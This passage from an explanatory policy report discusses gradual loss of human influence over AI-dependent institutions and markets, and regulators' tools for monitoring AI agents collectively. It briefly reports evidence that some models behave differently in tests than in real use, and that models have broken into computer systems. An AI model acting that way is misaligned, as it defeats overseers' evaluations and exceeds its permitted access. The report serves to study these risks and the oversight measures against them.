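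| Indicator | Sign of lost influence | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of national income | It falls far below 60% and stays there | People receive the gains as owners instead |
| Spending by AI systems without approval | It grows, and owners cannot say what it is for | Routine purchases within limits that people set |
| Public spending on schools and health | It falls as taxes on work bring in less | A recession or a smaller number of children |
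| Complexity of laws | Legislators cannot explain what they pass | They have always relied on expert staff |
| Effect of elections | New governments cannot change policies they campaigned against | Debt, treaties or courts limit them |

None of these signs would show that the loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reserves the term "permanent human disempowerment" for cases in which people have lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's future and any realistic means of regaining it. Delegation alone does not meet this definition. For example, cities depend so heavily on electricity that a week without it would be a disaster, but their residents can still change suppliers, regulate prices and build new power stations.

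A welfare agency that lets AI decide every claim can still reverse course, though with difficulty, if it keeps its own records, some staff who can judge a case, and a contract that allows it to change suppliers. If only the supplier's system holds the records and nobody outside the supplier understands the rules, switching the system off would stop payments to millions of people. The minister would still have the legal right to switch it off but could hardly use it. The agency can find out whether it could manage without the system by having staff handle a sample of claims on their own.

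Sahoo argues that such lost capacity can make recovery impossible. As institutions use their experts less, the experts leave, and rebuilding their departments means spending money on people who are slower than the AI systems they would replace. In Sahoo's simulation, institutions can no longer recover after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. These numbers come from the model's assumptions, not from observations of real institutions.

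People can also often restore lost skills. Countries have rebuilt whole administrations after wars, and an AI system that still followed instructions could help train new officials. The loss would become permanent only if something kept people from trying or succeeding, such as owners powerful enough to block the change or rival states that would overtake any country that attempted it.

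## Oversight of markets and societies as a whole

A welfare agency can test whether it could manage without an AI system by having its own staff handle some claims. No single organisation can run such a test for a whole market or society, because the result depends on what everyone else's systems do. Regulators and researchers have proposed ways to monitor and limit many systems at once. Some of these are already law, but legislators wrote most of those laws before AI agents were common.

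### Why tests of single systems miss collective failures

Suppose 100 funds each use an AI system that sells shares on 5% of trading days. If the systems choose those days independently, 20 or more funds will sell on the same day roughly once in 40,000 years. If one shared signal triggers them all, all 100 will sell together about once a month. In both cases, a tester who examines a single fund will find that its system sells on 5% of days, so noticing the difference requires comparing several funds' records.

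Comparing records still doesn't show how systems react to one another. Firms often test trading systems on historical prices, which stay the same however much a system sells. In a real market, its sales would lower the price and other systems would respond. Most tests also end before feedback loops appear, because a model's advice has to change what people do before it can affect the next model's training data. Testing software also can't show whether the office using it still employs anyone who could do the work without it.

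Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, drew a similar conclusion about finance in *Agents of change*, a June speech to central bankers. Breeden said regulators need to know whether the system as a whole can observe and contain AI agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models well.

### Finding out who relies on which models

A regulator could start by listing which firms use which models for which decisions. If one model turned out to influence 40% of mortgage lending, the regulator would know about the algorithmic monoculture before an error exposed it.

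Few regulators are close to having such a list. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, found that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI and had trouble collecting data, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025). The European Union has gone further, though for technology in general rather than AI specifically. Since January 2025 its financial firms have had to keep registers of their technology contracts, and in November 2025 supervisors used these registers to designate 19 critical providers. The providers included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops language models.

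A list of firms' contracts with software vendors can make a market look more diverse than it is. Suppose ten banks buy lending software from five vendors. If all five vendors built their products on the same language model, one error can reach all ten banks. Even a correct list of the underlying models wouldn't show which errors are shared by models from different developers. For lending or hiring, a regulator could send the same invented applications to every firm's system and count how often they all make the same mistake. The regulator wouldn't need to know how the models work, but firms would have to give it access, and the results would go out of date whenever firms changed models.

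Breeden also suggested that central banks use AI agents for monitoring, perhaps with a "digital twin" of the financial system that simulates how its members interact. This could reveal patterns that people would miss. But if the central banks' agents ran on the same few models as the firms' agents, both might fail to detect the same problems.

### Simulations and stress exercises

Simulations let regulators study how AI agents react to one another before firms trust them with real money. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building an artificial market for this purpose with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), some of the market's portfolio managers will follow fixed rules and others will be language models. Researchers will compare how the two kinds interpret information, divide their money and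 respond to constraints, and will look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. The project was still under way in June 2026.

Breeden said such work could also test remedies, including giving agents public policy objectives alongside their owners' goals. For example, an agent might sell more slowly when the whole market is falling. Its clients would then do worse in a crash than those of an agent without the objective. They would have a reason to leave, as with the navigation service that serves its users as a group, so the objective would probably have to be compulsory.

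The results of a simulation apply only to the agents in it. In earlier experiments, changing the wording of the prompt could alter how AI players chose routes, set prices or followed the crowd. Trading firms will tune their agents far more than researchers do. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking firms to supply the agents they use, but Breeden noted evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use.

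The Bank of England already runs exercises on collective behaviour, though with people rather than AI systems. An ordinary stress test checks whether each bank could survive a given loss. In a system-wide exploratory scenario, banks, insurers and funds say what they would do after a shock, learn how their combined actions would affect markets, and then respond again. The first of these exercises involved about 50 firms and ended in November 2024. The Bank compared the firms' plans and found that some funds were counting on loans that banks would not have been willing to make, which might not have been apparent from the funds' plans alone.

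A second exercise, on private markets, was in progress in July 2026, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Neither exercise was about AI agents. To include them, firms would have to run their agents in every round, because managers may not be able to predict what the agents would do. The first exercise also took almost a year and a half, long enough for a firm to replace its models more than once.

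There may still be time to prepare. The Bank reports that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for research, coding, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks, partly because its outputs are hard to predict and limit. It expects that firms may rely on AI more directly if the technology starts to outperform their older models in tests.

### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

The FSB proposed 12 "sound practices" for financial firms on 10 June 2026. Four concern the governance of AI across a firm, six cover the stages of developing and using it, and two deal with cyber risks, other technology risks and outside suppliers. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists board oversight, model selection, explainability and human oversight among the topics. The FSB (2026) said the practices are not an international standard.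 It also did not develop them for the risks that recent frontier models have created, although it thought some of the practices would help.

The FSB released the final guidance in October, still with 12 practices (Lai, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, 2026). Firms do not have to follow it, but the law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors and advises firms to keep a central inventory of their AI systems (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). Regulators lack a list of the AI systems firms use, and could create one by combining these inventories.

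The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices are mainly about what each firm should do, so every bank could follow them all and still sell at the same moment as the others. Careful model selection might make this more likely, if a hundred banks compare the same products and choose the same one. The board does encourage firms and supervisors to share information across borders, which would give them a better chance of noticing that banks are making the same choices.

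### Trading halts and speed limits

Limits can reduce damage even when nobody has foreseen the problem. A circuit breaker, for example, halts trading automatically after prices fall by a set amount. US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the 1987 crash. Currently, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index normally stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

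A pause can interrupt a spiral in which each sale causes more selling. During the Flash Crash of 2010, an automatic five-second pause in the main futures market was enough for prices to stop falling and begin to recover. Breeden raised the possibility of similar circuit breakers or "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

Such limits can also speed up the selling. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule that evening. Investors who feared being trapped by a halt had a reason to sell before it happened. US regulators found a similar problem with a rule that let certain money market funds block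 withdrawals when they ran short of easily sold assets. They removed that rule in 2023. AI agents that move bank deposits could respond to such a threshold faster than people do.

A halt also helps only if someone uses the time to learn something new. If every agent resumes with the same model and the same false report, the selling will resume too. Regulators could require a person at each firm to restart its agents after a halt, and the number of these decisions would be manageable.

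Kohli's simulation of AI advisers supported gentler limits, such as spreading trades over several days and capping the advisers' share of trading on busy days. Advisers probably wouldn't adopt these voluntarily, because an adviser who sells everything on the first day gets a better price if everyone else spreads their sales over five days. To enforce a cap, an exchange would also need to know which orders come from AI advisers. So far these limits are proposals with evidence from one simulation.

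Limits on how quickly sellers can change prices may do less to stop them from keeping prices high. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to announce the next day's price and keep it for 24 hours, so a station cannot answer a rival's price cut within minutes. But David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos (2019) found that stations in Perth gradually learned under this rule to coordinate on higher margins, with BP leading and the others following. The formula for tacit collusion suggests that the delay was too short to prevent this. For the two petrol stations in the earlier example, a discount factor of 0.6 was enough to keep prices high. A firm that discounts future profits by 10% a year would have a factor of about 0.99 even if it could change prices only once a month. Limiting the data that pricing software may use, as the RealPage settlement does, helps mainly when rivals' prices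 are private.

### Different suppliers, data and decision rules

Regulators could also try to make AI systems' decisions less alike. The most obvious way is to have firms use different suppliers, which protects them when one supplier fails. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including those of airlines, banks and hospitals. Organisations that used other security software could keep operating. But in Kohli's simulation, having more suppliers made no clear difference to extreme market falls unless a supplier failed.

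Using different data for different AI agents would help protect markets against false information. If half the agents in a market don't see a false report, they can buy from those that sell because of it. Training data is hard to vary because developers train models on much of the same text, but firms could at least use different news services.

Decision rules may matter most, because they determine when and how much an agent acts on its opinion. Suppose ten employers use the same hiring model and it ranks an applicant just below the cutoff for an interview. If they all follow the ranking, the applicant gets no interviews. Suppose instead that each employer fills a few interview places by a separate lottery among borderline applicants. If each lottery gives this applicant a 20% chance, the chance of at least one interview is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The model still makes the same error, but the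 employers no longer all repeat it. Different risk settings similarly keep investors from all acting alike, and they halved extreme falls in Kohli's simulation. A regulator can also check settings more easily than it can check how similar two language models are.

Varying the rules has drawbacks. An employer that fills some places by lottery passes over higher-ranked applicants. Investors whose rules trigger last may sell at the lowest price, so an adviser with a legal duty to each client would have to justify who gets which rule. The adviser could rotate the rules among clients, but no regulator is known to have approved this.

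Preparing for failure is another option. In a discussion of cyberattacks, Breeden asked whether financial firms need systems that let one institution take over another's basic functions, as in Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme of 2022, or the ability to rebuild their core systems from scratch. The same preparations would help a bank that had to switch off a faulty model, as long as the institution or system that took over didn't use that model too.

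### Who is responsible for an agent

Before regulators can stop an agent, or make someone pay for the harm it does, they have to find out whose it is. EU rules already require trading firms to record which algorithm made an investment decision. Alan Chan and co-authors proposed in 2024 that AI systems in general should carry identifiers, which could link an agent to information about its developer, its user and past incidents. Barr reported that some banks have found agents in customers' accounts without verifiable permission, and identifiers would help these banks. They could also reveal when thousands of apparently separate agents belong to one owner.

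People can run openly available models without an identifier, so the scheme would work only if exchanges, banks and shops refused unidentified agents. It could also expose a record of everything a person's agent buys, unless the designers limited who could see it.

Payments raise some of these questions sooner than trading does. Breeden said that people still approve most purchases themselves, but that technology firms, merchants and payment systems are working to automate that step, so that someone could tell an agent to book a holiday. Regulators and industry would then have to settle how a user consents to many purchases at once and who bears the loss when one is wrong or fraudulent. They would also have to prevent each company's agents from working only with its own partners. The Bank of England also points out that the same AI system can give different answers to the same request, while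 payment systems have to produce predictable and legally certain results. The British government planned to consult on the rules.

Breeden doubted that firms could realistically keep a "human in the loop", a person who approves each step, for everything agents do. If agents made a million payments a day and a person spent 30 seconds on each, each day's checks would take more than 8,300 hours. This would be a full day's work for about 1,200 people, who would probably approve almost everything. The human review that Article 14 of the AI Act requires faces the same limit. A more practical arrangement would have people set limits on amounts and purposes in advance and examine only the exceptions. Breeden thought more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be needed, but did not say what they should be.

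Liability can give firms a reason to check their agents. New EU rules for products sold from 9 December 2026 treat software as a product, so people can claim for harm from a defect without proving that the maker was careless. The rules cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the losses of tenants who paid too much rent or savers who sold shares in a crash.

Collective harm is also hard to fit into liability law. If 1,000 AI advisers sell at once and cause a crash, the crash would still have happened without any one of them. Courts have sometimes worked around similar problems. In 1980, women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug could not show which company had made the pills, so the Supreme Court of California let them hold the manufacturers liable in proportion to their market shares. But those manufacturers had all sold the same dangerous drug, while each AI adviser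 may have followed a sensible rule.

Legal scholars Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have proposed giving agents a legal identity through "algorithmic corporations". Each agent would act through a registered company that could own property and sign contracts. People harmed by an agent could sue its company even if the agent had copied itself or switched to another model. An owner could still leave the company with too little money to pay damages, so it would need minimum assets or insurance. Such companies could also bring the economy closer to Critch's production web of automated firms. That danger is smaller if people must own the companies and can close them, but company law alone would not ensure that owners understand what their agents do.

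### Registers, risk assessments and citizens' assemblies

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020, and the Dutch government launched a national one in 2022. People can use a register to find out that software affected their case and whom to ask about it, which many victims of the Dutch childcare scandal could not do. But officials have to fill it in. In November 2024, nine months after Britain's government announced that its register would be compulsory for departments, *The Guardian* reported that no department had added an entry since the announcement. Departments have published dozens since then. A register would be more useful against failures like Robodebt if it also showed how many decisions people challenged and what share were overturned.

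Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to addressing collective effects. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these companies must assess the risks their services create for society, including effects on public debate, elections and mental health. The assessment must consider how their recommendation systems contribute to these risks. The Act also requires the companies to reduce the risks, pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide sales.

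This law would cover a ranking change like Facebook's in 2018, which makes it one of the few instruments that can address feedback loops. In December 2024 the European Commission opened a case against TikTok over its handling of election risks, after Romania had annulled the first round of a presidential vote. But each company writes its own risk assessment, covering only its own service. Companies also can't easily tell how politicians would behave under a different ranking unless they test it on whole regions. It is less clear how far the law covers chatbots. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the law's threshold, but people also use chatbots for many things other than search.

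Article 34 requires companies to find risks, but somebody still has to decide which effects are acceptable, and a citizens' assembly could help. Organisers choose members by lottery to resemble the population, let them hear from experts and opposing sides, and ask for recommendations. Ireland's assembly recommended changing the country's abortion law in 2017, and voters approved a change the next year. An assembly on AI could consider what a news feed should reward, or whether a benefits office should tolerate more fraud in order to accuse fewer innocent people. But governments can ignore the recommendations. France's president promised to pass on the proposals of a 2019–20 climate assembly "without filter", but parliament weakened or dropped many of them. Members who prepared by asking the same chatbot might also arrive with the same arguments.

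### Decisions reserved for people

The law can also reserve certain decisions for people. Since 2017, German authorities have been allowed to fully automate an administrative decision only if a law permits it and the decision requires no discretion. In November 2024, the US and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such rules can preserve some human influence, and they are more practical than having a person review every payment because they apply to far fewer decisions.

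Rules that reserve decisions for people don't guarantee that the person in charge understands the decision. A minister who depends on AI for the facts may do little more than sign. Rules about discretion also don't prevent calculation errors. Robodebt's averaging required no discretion, so Germany's condition that automated decisions involve none would not have stopped it, though the condition that another law must allow the automation might have. For reserving a decision to have much effect, the office would need staff who sometimes prepare it without AI.

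### Taxes on AI use

*Position* (2026), which warns that governments could lose interest in their citizens, proposes a token tax, a surcharge on AI companies' sales of tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads or writes, and many AI companies already charge customers by the token. Governments would collect the tax where customers use the AI, so a developer could not avoid it by moving its computers abroad.

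The tax could make employers slower to replace workers. In the earlier example, a worker produced 100, could earn 40 elsewhere, and competed with software that cost 50, which led to a wage of 45. A 40% tax raises the cost of the software to 70 and the wage to 55. But if the software's price falls to 10, the tax raises its cost only to 14, and the employer will still use it. A fixed tax per token wouldn't shrink as the price per token fell, but different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and a company that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't buy tokens.

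It is also doubtful that a token tax would keep governments dependent on citizens. If people buy most of the AI services, the government has a reason to care whether they can afford them. If automated companies buy most of them, the revenue is much like oil money, because it depends little on what citizens earn. The tax could then pay for schools and pensions, but citizens would have to secure that spending through their votes rather than their value as taxpayers.

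Taxes on specific harms can work more directly. In Braess's example, a toll on the shortcut worth slightly more than 25 minutes of a driver's time would keep everyone off it and cut each trip from 80 minutes to 65. The city could calculate that toll because it has a map of the roads. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how AI advice affects a market, and a tax on all tokens would fall as heavily on a harmless translation as on advice that adds to a crash.

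### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the Accord. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

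The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed but told reporters it was only a start. In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

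These controls mostly address accidents and misuse. The Accord names cyber, biological and chemical risks, as well as models breaking into computer systems without anyone intending it, which several companies had already reported. Even if an auditor confirmed that every control at all six companies works, their models could still reject the same job applicants, keep prices high together or recommend the same two parties. The Accord does not ask anyone to compare the companies' models or study how their customers' agents interact.

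It could still become a starting point, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and together have much of the usage data that regulators lack. They could agree to give all their models the same test cases and let an outside body publish how often the models fail on the same ones. However, adopting the same safety methods may also make the companies' models more similar. That risk might be worth taking if the methods prevent serious accidents, but someone would have to measure the similarity to know.

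### Where the instruments leave gaps

The table shows which mechanisms each of the main instruments addresses. Feedback loops are covered least. Article 34 applies to feedback loops on large platforms, but none of the instruments tracks what people and successive language models learn from one another.

| Instrument | Mechanism | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of models in use | Shared mistakes | Early stage | Different models share errors |
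| Project Logos | Shared mistakes, reactions between agents | In progress | Real agents may behave differently |
| System-wide stress exercises | Reactions between firms | In use, without AI agents | Slow compared with changes in AI |
| FSB practices | Reliance within each firm | Final but voluntary | Little on firms' combined effects |
| Trading halts | Spirals of selling | In use | Can cause a rush to sell first |
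| Trading caps and staged trades | Spirals of selling | Tested in simulation | Firms gain by opting out |
| Varied decision rules | Shared mistakes | Tested in simulation | Some people get worse settings |
| Agent identifiers | Reactions between agents | Mostly proposed | Open models can avoid them |
| Liability | Careless delegation | Partly law | No single agent causes the harm |
| Government registers | Repeated official errors | In use in some countries | Rarely show error rates |
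| Article 34 | Feedback loops, elections | Law | Companies assess themselves |
| Citizens' assemblies | Lost influence, poor proxies | Occasional use | Governments can ignore them |
| Reserved decisions | Lost influence | Law in some areas | People may only sign |
| Token taxes | Lost influence | Proposed | Revenue may not depend on citizens |
| White House Accord | None directly | Voluntary, first deadlines in December 2026 | Auditors check companies separately |
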